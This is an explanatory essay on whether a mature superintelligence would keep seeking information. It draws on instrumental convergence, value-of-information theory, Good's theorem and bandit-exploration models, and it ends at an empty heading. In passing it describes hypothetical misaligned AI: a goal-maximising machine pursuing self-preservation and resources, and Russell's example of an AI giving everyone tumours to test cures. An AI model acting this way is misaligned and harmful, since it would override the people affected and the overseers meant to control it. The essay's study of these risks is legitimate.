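# Whether the instrumental value of information sustains curiosity in a mature superintelligence

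## What is being asked, and three things called curiosity

Almost any agent that pursues a goal has reason to learn about its surroundings while it knows little about them. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether that reason lasts once the agent knows a great deal. The disagreement matters most for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because such a system might eventually learn nearly everything its goals require.

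Suppose a machine wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. At first it must learn which ores contain titanium, how to extract the metal, how to cut it without waste, and where to look when the Earth's supply runs low. After a million years, its furnaces run as well as physics permits, so far as it can tell, and it has surveyed every deposit within reach. Does it still study anything? If it does, is that only because a better furnace might yield more cubes, or does it care about finding things out? The example comes from *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They use it to make a point about happiness, but it suits a question about knowledge just as well because the machine's only goal has nothing to do with knowledge.

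### The terms

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to achieve a terminal goal. Cubes are the machine's terminal goal, and knowledge of titanium ore is an instrumental one. If the machine could make just as many cubes without that knowledge, it would have no reason to acquire it.

*Convergent instrumental goals* are instrumental goals that are useful for a very wide range of terminal goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different terminal goals (he calls them final goals) would pursue several of the same intermediate ones, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving their own thinking. He expects agents to value "many kinds of information" as a means, but he sees no general reason for an agent to pursue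 knowledge it cannot use, since it may not value knowledge for its own sake. He adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. His version of the convergence thesis therefore allows for an agent that stops learning.

An agent's *world model* is its set of beliefs about how its environment works and responds to its actions. The agent improves that model through *information-seeking*, which is any behaviour that gathers knowledge, whatever the motive, such as running an experiment, reading or pointing a telescope. Seeking information often means giving up something else. If the cube machine spends a week on an untested furnace design, it loses the cubes that its best furnace would have made that week. *Exploration* is trying options in order to learn about them, and *exploitation* is using the best option known so far.

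In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. A *mature superintelligence* is one that also has an accurate world model and large resources. That model can be accurate without being complete, and Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because it too would face physical and computational limits. The question of whether it stays curious depends on this, since an omniscient agent would have nothing left to find out.

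### Behaviour, drive and value

The word "curiosity" has no single meaning, even in technical writing. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, surveyed research on animals and machines and noted that researchers have used it as an umbrella term, mostly for behaviour that seeks information or knowledge. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, instead defines it as an intrinsic drive to explore and understand. This is closer to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's account of a motivational drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. Someone who says that a superintelligence would "have to be curious" could mean the behaviour, the drive, or something more ambitious.

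Nate Soares pulls the meanings apart in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He counts three:

- Curiosity can be a series of behaviours that help, in certain contexts, with figuring out the world. This is information-seeking.
- It can be a drive, which evolution used to produce useful behaviour in humans. A *curiosity drive* is a built-in or trained push towards the novel or unexplained that works without calculating its usefulness. A hungry animal will sometimes inspect a strange object before it eats.
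- It can be something people care about for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun. Valuing discovery in this way, as a terminal goal, is *terminal curiosity*.

Soares argues for keeping them apart using the example of survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee needs to survive the errand because, as he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Humans stay alive largely through instinct, including the fear of death. The robot could instead reason that a truck would destroy it and prevent it from delivering the coffee, and so reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks. It would stay alive without fearing anything or valuing its own existence except as a means of getting the coffee. Bostrom gives a more everyday example. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, because failing to file causes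 trouble that interferes with most other aims, but we wouldn't normally say that humans have a drive to fill in tax forms.

Soares thinks the same holds for learning. To achieve anything difficult, an AI probably has to notice when something surprises it and keep attending to it until it has a theory it can use. The feeling of curiosity leads humans to do this, whereas the cube machine could do it because it has concluded that it tends to end up with fewer cubes when it leaves surprises unexplained.

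A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* extends the idea to a fleet of robots that pool their experience. Each robot could act on a single hypothesis about the world until it succeeded or wrecked itself, while a shared model learned from the results. The fleet would learn even though each robot looked closed-minded. If this is right, an individual machine can get the benefits of curiosity without feeling curious or even behaving as if it were.

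People find this hard to picture because the three things occur together in humans. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites work showing that humans find exploring and learning rewarding in itself, and that the brain processes this inner reward and external rewards through heavily overlapping circuits. Humans also tend to approve of their own curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that this approval takes mental machinery beyond the impulse to investigate. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky suggested that evolution gave humans a taste for novelty so that they would explore, and that humans now explore for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

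The survival argument defeats the inference from "the AI must investigate things" to "the AI will care about discovery", but it does not establish that an AI will lack the drive or the value. Soares allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive, and says only that he suspects the conclusion that it will care about discovery is false as well as badly supported. Another commenter feels strongly that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default, because a drive helps a mind to learn before it is clever enough to plan its own learning. Both could be right, since the need to investigate and a curiosity drive can be logically independent and still occur together most of the time. Whether they do in trained systems is an empirical question.

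### Two questions with independent answers

"Will a mature superintelligence be curious?" is two questions. The question about behaviour is whether the agent keeps seeking information after its world model has become good. The question about value is whether the agent has terminal curiosity and, if so, whether it keeps it. A curiosity drive matters to both, since it can keep an agent exploring after exploration has stopped being useful, and it can grow into something the agent values, as it seems to have done in humans. But neither answer determines the other, and an agent could fit any combination of the two.

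The cube machine might lack terminal curiosity and also stop learning. It has the best process it ever expects to find, and further research would leave it with fewer cubes overall, so it stops doing research. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which does something similar. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less.

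The same machine would never stop investigating if it kept facing new problems. A rival civilisation might keep inventing ways to steal its titanium, or the stars it mines might behave in ways it cannot fully predict. It would run observatories and laboratories for as long as it existed, all for the sake of making cubes. An observer who saw only the laboratories might wrongly conclude that the machine valued knowledge for its own sake.

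An agent could also value discovery and go on discovering. Genewein and colleagues describe such an agent, the "knowledge-seeking" agent, which always picks the action it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the environment the most. It has terminal curiosity because its designers built it in. In a world with endless things to learn, it would keep learning indefinitely.

Terminal curiosity with no information-seeking is the hardest combination to picture. It can occur when the knowledge-seeking agent is in a small world that it can learn completely. As Genewein and colleagues observe, the agent loses interest in each mechanism once it has learned how the mechanism works. After it has learned the last one, it expects no action to teach it anything, so it stops seeking information although its goal has not changed. An agent with mixed goals can stop well before it knows everything. If it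 values discovery a little and cubes a great deal, it may always judge that an hour is better spent on cubes than in the laboratory.

An argument about one question therefore often does little to answer the other. Even if a mature agent must keep watching a changing world, it may not value what it learns. And an agent that loves discovery might not give it up when useful learning runs out.

"Possible" here means logically possible. This use rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal. Bostrom does not say that such agents are likely or easy to build. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the thesis for language models because he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He also argues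 that an intelligence without such values would have no way to pick out what is relevant, so it would face more possibilities than any physical computer could evaluate.

If Heylighen is right, the cube machine is a poor guide to the AI systems people build, and a system that learned from human writing might have picked up some of the human taste for discovery. The second point extends his argument and is hard to reconcile with his view that language models have no autonomous goals. On that view, the taste could shape a model's answers without the model wanting to discover anything. Either way, his objection is about which minds anyone could build, so it doesn't remove the difference between seeking knowledge and valuing it.

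### Why people ask

Much of the interest in this question comes from the hope that a curious superintelligence would be good for humanity. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares report often meeting the argument that any truly intelligent system would have to value novelty and the creative spirit, since a mind that stayed in its ruts could hardly count as intelligent. People who make this argument conclude that superintelligence would bring a golden age. Elon Musk expressed a similar hope in 2023, when he described the plans of his AI company, xAI. He suggested that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without.

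The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. He also objected that an AI that found human flourishing interesting would after a while know a lot about it and want to study something else.

Musk proposed building curiosity into an AI, whereas the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is that curiosity will develop with intelligence without being built in. Soares's three-way distinction counts only against the second view. Alexander's objection is a problem for both, because he argues that even an AI with terminal curiosity would have no lasting place for people.

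The question also bears on what a future run by AIs would be worth, with or without humans in it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness among a few human qualities, any one of which, if lost, would take most of the expected value of the future with it. By boredom he means the need for a steady supply of new insight, which is close to terminal curiosity. He imagines aliens who lack it and spend their civilisation's entire existence replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered.

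One commenter asked whether this was a human standard or only Yudkowsky's own, since many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. If it is only his own, a future without terminal curiosity loses less than he fears. But anyone who shares his standard would take no comfort in endless research done only to make more cubes, because nothing in that universe would care about the findings for their own sake.

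Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a mature agent explores less and less as further learning becomes less useful, and that a mind that began without a love of discovery would see no reason to acquire one. One objection is that the world may remain too large or changeable for learning to ever stop being useful. Another is that training may give an AI a drive to explore that it then keeps.

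## What information is worth to an agent with a goal

Anyone who holds that learning becomes less useful needs a way to measure how useful it is. Decision theory has one. An agent can act now on what it already believes, or it can find something out first and then act. The *value of information* is how much better it expects to do, by its own goals, if it finds out first:

value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

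Here *a* stands for an action, *e* for a possible result of the enquiry, and P(e) for the probability the agent now gives that result. EU is expected utility, the average of how good the possible outcomes are by the agent's goals, weighted by their probabilities. The last term is the best the agent can expect if it acts at once. The first term is what it can expect if it waits for the result and then takes the best action in light of it, averaged over all possible results because the agent doesn't yet know which one it will get.

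The engineer Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in *Information Value Theory* (1966), and a year later the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never has negative value. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the subject to earlier work, at least as far back as the statistician David Blackwell's on comparing experiments.

### Two ways to make cubes

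Suppose the titanium-cube machine has a reliable process, A, that makes 100 cubes per run. It has also designed a new process, B. The machine thinks there is a 30% chance that B makes 120 cubes on every run and a 70% chance that it makes only 80.

On average, B would make 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 80 = 92 cubes, so a machine that has to choose now will use A and get 100. With a perfect test of B, it would switch to B if B makes 120 and otherwise stay with A. Before the test, it therefore expects 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106 cubes. The information is worth 6 cubes per run, all from the 30% of cases in which the test changes the machine's choice.

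The same test is worth only 0.2 cubes per run if the chance that B is better falls to 0.01 or rises to 0.99. At 0.99, the machine would already be using B, so the test could only save it from the rare case in which B is worse. The value peaks at 10 cubes, when the chance is 0.5. In this example, the remaining information becomes less valuable as the machine becomes more certain in either direction.

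The machine only has to learn the answer once, however. Over 1,000 runs, the test is worth 6,000 cubes if the chance is 0.3 and 200 cubes if it is 0.01. Suppose the test shuts the furnace down for five runs and so costs 500 cubes. The machine should pay for it in the first case and refuse in the second. But if it plans a million runs, the test is worth 200,000 cubes even at a chance of 0.01, and 500 is a bargain. So near-certainty doesn't end research by itself. A lot depends on the agent's *horizon*, meaning how far ahead, or over how many later decisions, it counts the results of acting now. (The machine could also learn about B by using it for a while, which makes this a problem of repeated choice over time.)

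Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test gives the right result 80% of the time, whichever process is better. If the chance that B is better starts at 0.3, a result favouring B raises it to about 0.63, which is enough to make the machine switch, and the test is worth 2 cubes per run. If the chance starts at 0.01, the same result raises it only to about 0.04. The machine would keep using A whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing, even over a million runs.

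Four such tests might be worth having even though one isn't. If their errors are independent, the machine should switch to B when all four favour it, and that possibility makes the set worth about 0.05 cubes per run. So a well-informed agent can have no use for a single piece of weak evidence and still have reason to run a large study.

Knowledge can also serve several decisions at once. A fact about metals that makes no difference to the furnaces might matter for the machine's spacecraft. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the general result in its title. When the decisions are separate, this follows because the value of the information is the sum of its values for each decision, and none of these can be negative. An agent with enormous projects will therefore find uses for facts that a smaller agent could ignore.

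### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out the probability that it wins given only that a champion jockey is riding it, or given that and everything else you know. On one view of probability, both figures are correct relative to their evidence. The puzzle is why you should base your bet on the second figure rather than the first.

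Good's answer was that a rational agent expects to do at least as well by its own goals if it uses more evidence, provided that the evidence is free. The proof takes a few lines. Let a* be the action that looks best now. When a result e comes in, a* is still available, so the best action given e must be at least as good as a* given e. This is true for every possible result, so it is also true on average:

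Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a* | e) = EU(a*) = maxₐ EU(a)

The left-hand side is what the agent expects if it looks first, and the right-hand side is what it expects if it acts now. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income will do at least as well choosing a tax regime for each state as choosing a single national one, because it could still choose the national regime for every state.

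Torsell shows that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished for decades. Recent work on AI still uses the theorem. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates it as the claim that a Bayesian agent (one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) trusts a more informed version of itself. Good had argued that consulting one's own records counts as an observation. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses the theorem's inequality to value the past observations an agent might retrieve.

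The two sides of the inequality are equal when a* remains the best action whatever the agent finds out. Information that could not change any action therefore has no instrumental value, which is the part of the theorem that matters most for a mature superintelligence. The cube machine might be able to work out the weather on a planet that burned up long ago. If no possible answer would affect anything it ever does, it has no instrumental reason to try, even if trying took no resources, but an agent with terminal curiosity might try anyway.

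How much an agent can learn therefore differs from how much it has reason to learn. The machine could run out of useful questions while most of the universe remained unexplained. It could also have a very accurate model and still spend a thousand years on one uncertain decision because so much was at stake.

### When the theorem fails

Information is free, as Ahmed and Salow explain, only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. Looking also mustn't alter the thing the agent wants to know about. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed, he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but that test used it up.

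The agent must also expect to handle the evidence rationally. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner would do better not to see the experiment.

The theorem also depends on the theory of choice, and it fails in *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the action would be evidence of, including things it doesn't cause. Suppose you can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. She offers you a free look inside. Skyrms argues that an evidential agent will refuse, because it knows it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

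Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample, in which an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can judge its direction only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, you can only narrow it to 52, 53 or 54 by looking, and since two of those are even, you would think the position is probably even. The reverse happens when the position is even. If someone offers you bets on odd and even, you may therefore do better not to look. The example works only if you don't know exactly what evidence you have received, and some philosophers deny that such ignorance is possible. A machine that kept an exact log of its sensor readings, and knew how its sensors erred, would probably avoid the problem.

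Other agents are a more practical concern. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing that learning something can leave a person worse off because of how others respond. If a rival sees the cube machine surveying an asteroid, the rival may guess that it contains titanium and get there first. For this reason, a superintelligence with competitors might sometimes choose not to look, although it could often look in secret.

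London and Mohseni also extend the theorem to an agent that is unsure of its own values. They imagine an arborist and a baker arguing over a rare orange until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent expects to gain by working out what it values before it acts. An agent with an excellent world model could still have more to learn about its own values, though the cube machine probably has little, since its goal is so simple.

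### From one agent to almost any agent

Good's theorem applies to an agent with a particular goal, while the convergence thesis Bostrom defends is about agents in general, including those whose goals nobody knows. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects the two.

Tarsney describes a position by the *lotteries* an agent in it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen goals. The random choice favours no outcome and can produce any pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, this agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. If the first also offers a lottery that the second lacks, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first position.

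Free information fits this pattern because an agent can ignore what it learns, so it keeps every lottery it had before and may gain new ones. Without the test, the cube machine can choose a certain 100 cubes, a 30% chance of 120 and a 70% chance of 80, or some mixture of the two. By running the test first, it can also get a 30% chance of 120 and a 70% chance of 100. The test would be just as useful to a machine that wanted as few cubes as possible. That machine would use B only if the test showed that B makes fewer cubes than A, and it would expect 86 cubes per run instead of 92, again an improvement of 6. A machine that wanted exactly 100 cubes would gain nothing, since A already guarantees them.

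By Tarsney's argument, acquiring information is in this sense a convergent instrumental goal, but the guarantee is weak because "at least as likely" includes cases where the information opens up no new lottery. The agent is then indifferent, and in Tarsney's model an indifferent agent picks at random.

The result also assumes that information is free, which Tarsney accepts is almost never literally true. Once the test uses up 500 cubes, a machine that takes it can no longer be certain of getting the full output of A. Each choice now offers something that the other lacks, so the argument doesn't determine which one a random agent will prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could settle all such cases without more knowledge of what the agent wants. He defends the idealised result as a useful approximation, much as results about infinitely repeated games are useful although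 no real game goes on forever. That seems fair for a young agent that can learn a great deal with very few resources, but it is less helpful for a mature agent, whose remaining questions may take many resources to answer.

### What knowledge costs

Bostrom's original account of convergence already recognized that knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire and require storage and processing, and that an agent may prefer to have less of them. In his example, a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, has little reason to correct every inconsistency. Other agents may value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, or because it helps them keep a commitment.

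He makes one large exception for an agent with nearly unlimited ambitions that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future. Such an agent would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind. This gives it a reason to become a mature superintelligence, but once it has secured that position, it has to justify each further improvement by what the improvement will add.

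Whether information is worth gathering also depends on what else the agent could be doing. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After it has made them, it might check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if nothing else would serve its goal better, it never has a reason to stop. The cube machine can always make more cubes instead, so the agent with the more modest goal may be the one that keeps investigating forever.

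### Useful is not the same as pursued

Even when information is worth the effort of getting it for some goal, an agent won't necessarily pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

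Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek power, but the point applies to information too. He discusses Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living human tumours to test treatments. The experiment would produce much useful information, but an agent that cared about people wouldn't run it. Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it could run the experiment.

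Part of the answer is that the value of information, properly calculated, already includes everything the agent cares about. If an agent minds hurting people, the harm lowers the experiment's value, just as lost cubes lower the value of testing B. Thorstad's argument then counts against predictions based on only one of the agent's goals.

Some agents may refuse certain actions whatever the results. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to a kind of action is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities roughly cancel out, and the agent may still be more likely than not to choose the useful option. Tarsney makes this argument about power and leaves the details for later work, but it also applies to learning. However, it depends on the assumption that we know nothing about the agent's preferences. Developers choose what to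 train into an AI, and Tarsney allows that real systems might predictably be disinclined to seek power.

Agents are probably more likely to pursue information they could use than power they could use. Taking power usually means taking it from someone, but an agent can read a thermometer without wronging anybody, so most agents with a use for the temperature will check it.

Thorstad's further point, about degree, is harder to answer. An agent could want to learn and still give research only a small share of its resources, just as most people want money but very few would do whatever it takes to get more. The cube machine, for example, might keep one laboratory open and turn the rest of the galaxy into furnaces.

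## When an optimal agent stops trying new options

The cube machine could test its new process before choosing. But an agent can often learn about an option only by using it in place of the best one it knows. The standard model of this situation is the *multi-armed bandit problem*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several levers to pull, without knowing their payoffs, and tries to collect as much as possible in total. The statisticians Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to the slot machine, called a one-armed bandit because it takes people's money. They see a worthier use of the model in clinical trials, where doctors must choose among treatments of unknown effectiveness for many successive patients.

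### One test, worked by hand

Suppose one lever always pays 0.6. Nobody has tried the other. With probability p it pays 1 on every pull, and otherwise it pays 0 on every pull. The agent has N pulls left.

A single pull of the untried lever settles the matter. The agent gives up the 0.6 it would have had from the known lever and gets p on average, so the test costs it 0.6 − p. In return, it has a probability p of gaining an extra 0.4 on each of the N − 1 pulls that remain. The test is worthwhile when

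p × 0.4 × (N − 1) > 0.6 − p

The agent should test the lever only if it has at least 4 pulls left when p is 0.3, or at least 1,499 when p is 0.001. With a million pulls left, it should test the lever even if the chance of success is only about one in 660,000. As with the cube machine's test of process B, a long future can justify trying an option that will almost certainly fail.

But after one pull, the agent knows whether the lever's reward is 1 or 0, so it has no reason to test that lever again, however long its future is. In this example, a longer future makes more options worth testing, but a thousand untried levers of this kind would justify at most a thousand tests. The agent would stop sooner if it found a lever with a reward of 1, since none can give more.

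Many models have no last pull, and the agent values a payoff less the later it comes. With a *discount factor* g between 0 and 1, a payoff one pull from now counts g times as much as the same payoff today, one two pulls from now counts g² times as much, and so on. All the later pulls together count as much as g + g² + g³ + … = g/(1 − g) pulls today, which replaces N − 1 in the formula. The test is worthwhile when g is above about 0.71 if p is 0.3, and above about 0.9993 if p is 0.001.

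An agent's lifespan therefore matters less than how much it cares about the distant future. An agent with g = 0.99 behaves here like one with 100 pulls left. It will ignore any such lever with less than about a 1.5% chance of success, even if it expects to live forever.

### The Gittins index

The calculation is harder when several levers are uncertain and the agent has a different record of wins and losses for each. The statistician John Gittins solved this bandit problem for an agent that discounts future rewards at a constant rate and can keep pulling levers forever, provided that the levers are independent and change only when the agent pulls them. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story about a well-known mathematician who thought the problem was of a kind that couldn't be solved, and said so when he heard that someone had solved it.

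His method gives each lever a score, the *Gittins index*, as follows:

1. Take one uncertain lever and ignore the others. Imagine that the only alternative is a lever with a known, constant payoff s.
2. Find the value of s at which the agent would be indifferent between trying the uncertain lever and taking the constant payoff from now on. In working this out, allow the agent to try the uncertain lever for a while and then switch. That value of s is the lever's index.
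3. Do the same for every lever, pull the one with the highest index, and recalculate its index in light of the result.

The index is also the highest average payoff per pull that the agent can get from the lever by choosing when to quit, with both payoffs and pulls discounted, as *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) sets out. For the untried lever, with p = 0.3 and g = 0.9, the best plan is to pull once and quit if it pays 0. If it pays 1, the agent keeps pulling forever, which counts as 10 pulls after discounting. The expected winnings are 0.3 × 10 = 3, the expected number of pulls is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, and the index is 3/3.7, or about 0.81.

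So the agent should choose this lever over a guaranteed 0.8, although a single pull pays only 0.3 on average. The lever's index exceeds that average by about 0.51 because of the chance to learn. After one pull, the index equals the lever's payoff, either 1 or 0, and the chance to learn no longer adds value.

The value of learning about a lever shrinks more gradually when payoffs are noisy. Suppose the levers are coins that pay out on heads. A new coin and a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses might both seem to have a 50% chance of heads, but the new one has the higher index because it could turn out to be much better than it looks, and the agent can drop it if it turns out worse. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that the index never falls as the agent's initial uncertainty about the lever increases.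 *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) studies a version for a fixed number of rounds, in which the index depends on the lever's estimated payoff, the uncertainty of that estimate and the number of rounds left.

A mature agent has already resolved much of this uncertainty. While it pulls one lever, the indices of the others don't change, so it returns to exploring only if poor results lower the current lever's index below one of theirs.

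### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Some searches end in a single choice. A company may study several ways to make a product but build only one factory. Weitzman (1979) modelled this in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* with a character called Pandora, who faces a set of closed boxes. Each holds an unknown prize and costs something to open. She may open as many as she likes but can keep only the best prize she finds.

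Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, which is the size of a prize already in hand that would make her indifferent about opening that box. If there is no delay, the reservation price z of a box is the solution of

cost of opening = expected value of max(prize − z, 0)

The right-hand side counts only the amount by which the prize might exceed z, because Pandora keeps what she has if it doesn't. Under his rule, if she opens a box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation price. She should stop when the best prize she has found is larger than the reservation price of every closed box.

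Scully and Terenin work through a case in which an agent already has a prize of 10. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Each costs 1 to open. The reservation price of A is 12, because if she already had 12, a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 more would be worth exactly the cost of opening the box. The reservation price of B is 13, because a 1/5 chance of gaining 5 is worth the same. Both are above 10 and B's is higher, so she should open B first. If she finds 18, she stops. If B is empty, she opens A and then stops. On average, she ends up with 11.4 after costs, compared with 11.3 if she starts with A. If she starts with a prize of 13.5, she should open neither box, even though B might hold 18.

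It is best to open B first even though A has a much better average. Weitzman gives a similar example from industrial research. One technology costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 1/5 chance of saving 240 and a 4/5 chance of saving nothing. The best plan starts with the second, although the first is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher expected saving. A large success would end the search early, and after a failure the company can still develop the safer technology.

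An ideal searcher therefore tries many long shots early, and the options it leaves for later tend to be less promising. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out that Pandora can work out the order of her search before she opens any boxes, though when she stops depends on what she finds.

For a box that holds a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, Weitzman gives a reservation price of R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening it. Pandora should open the box only if p × (R − y) is more than c, where y is the best prize she already has. Each success raises y, which makes the remaining boxes less attractive.

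For the cube machine, research therefore becomes harder to justify as its furnaces approach the physical limit. Suppose its best process makes 100 cubes per run and no process can make more than 101. A project that sacrifices 500 cubes for a 1% chance of reaching that limit is worthwhile only if the machine has more than 50,000 runs left. A machine with a million runs left should do the project. Once the machine makes 101 cubes per run, no such project is worth even one cube, however many runs remain.

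### Noisy payoffs and exploration with no end date

An agent with an unlimited future and no discounting may never be able to stop exploring completely if payoffs are noisy. A worse option can outperform a better one by chance, so no finite record proves which is better.

Statisticians measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less it collects on average than it would by always pulling the best lever. Herbert Robbins showed in 1952 that an agent with two levers could bring its regret per pull down towards zero. The agent tests one lever or the other at times that are set in advance and become increasingly rare. At all other times, it pulls whichever lever has done better so far. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024), this strategy became the prototype for a class of methods in control engineering.

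Lai and Robbins later worked out how much testing an agent needs. Their theorem covers any rule that performs well whatever the payoffs turn out to be, in the sense that its regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of pulls. In a long run of n pulls, such a rule must pull each inferior lever at least about

log n / D

times on average, where log is the natural logarithm. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from the inferior lever show that it isn't as good as the best one. If the inferior lever pays 1 with probability a, the best lever pays 1 with probability b, and both otherwise pay nothing, then

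D = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose the best lever pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%. D is then about 0.02, and the agent must pull the worse lever about 49 × log n times:

| Total pulls so far | Pulls of the worse lever | Typical wait until the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 680 | 20,000 pulls |
| 1 billion | about 1,020 | 20 million pulls |
| 1 trillion | about 1,350 | 20 billion pulls |

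The agent never makes a last test, but almost all of its pulls go to the better lever.

The logarithm comes from weighing the loss from a mistake against its probability. Suppose the agent has pulled a lever m times and it looks inferior. If it were actually the best, the chance of such a misleading record would shrink exponentially with m, roughly as e^(−mD). The loss from wrongly giving up on it grows only in proportion to n. The agent therefore has to reduce the chance of that mistake to about 1/n, which takes about (log n)/D pulls.

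Lai and Robbins also found a way to achieve this minimum in the long run. The agent calculates an *upper confidence bound* for each lever, an optimistic estimate of how good it might be given its record. One common version, which Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe, is

average payoff so far + √(α log t / m)

where t is the total number of pulls, m is the number of pulls of this lever, and α is a constant. The agent pulls the lever with the highest bound. If it neglects a lever, m stays the same while log t slowly rises, so the bound creeps up until the lever is due for another test. The test then raises m and brings the bound down again. *MINTS* (2026) presents a recent algorithm that chooses levers partly at random, and its pulls of each inferior lever also grow no faster than the logarithm of time.

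The agent has to test a worse option most when it is nearly as good as the best one. If the better lever pays out 60% of the time, the agent has to pull a lever that pays out 59% of the time about 100 times as often as one that pays out 50%, although each pull gives up only a tenth as much expected payout. A mature agent of this kind would therefore do most of its remaining exploration where the answer made the least difference to any one decision.

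This is probably the closest the basic theory comes to permanent information-seeking, and it depends on the agent giving the distant future full weight. An agent that discounts the future can permanently abandon a lever, even the best one. Knowledge can also remove the need for endless testing. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) cites earlier algorithms whose total regret stays below a fixed limit because they are given the best lever's average reward in advance. A mature superintelligence might learn something similar from physics. If the cube machine knew that its best available process made 101 cubes per run on average, it would have much less reason to doubt a process that reliably achieved that average.

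### Stopping at good enough

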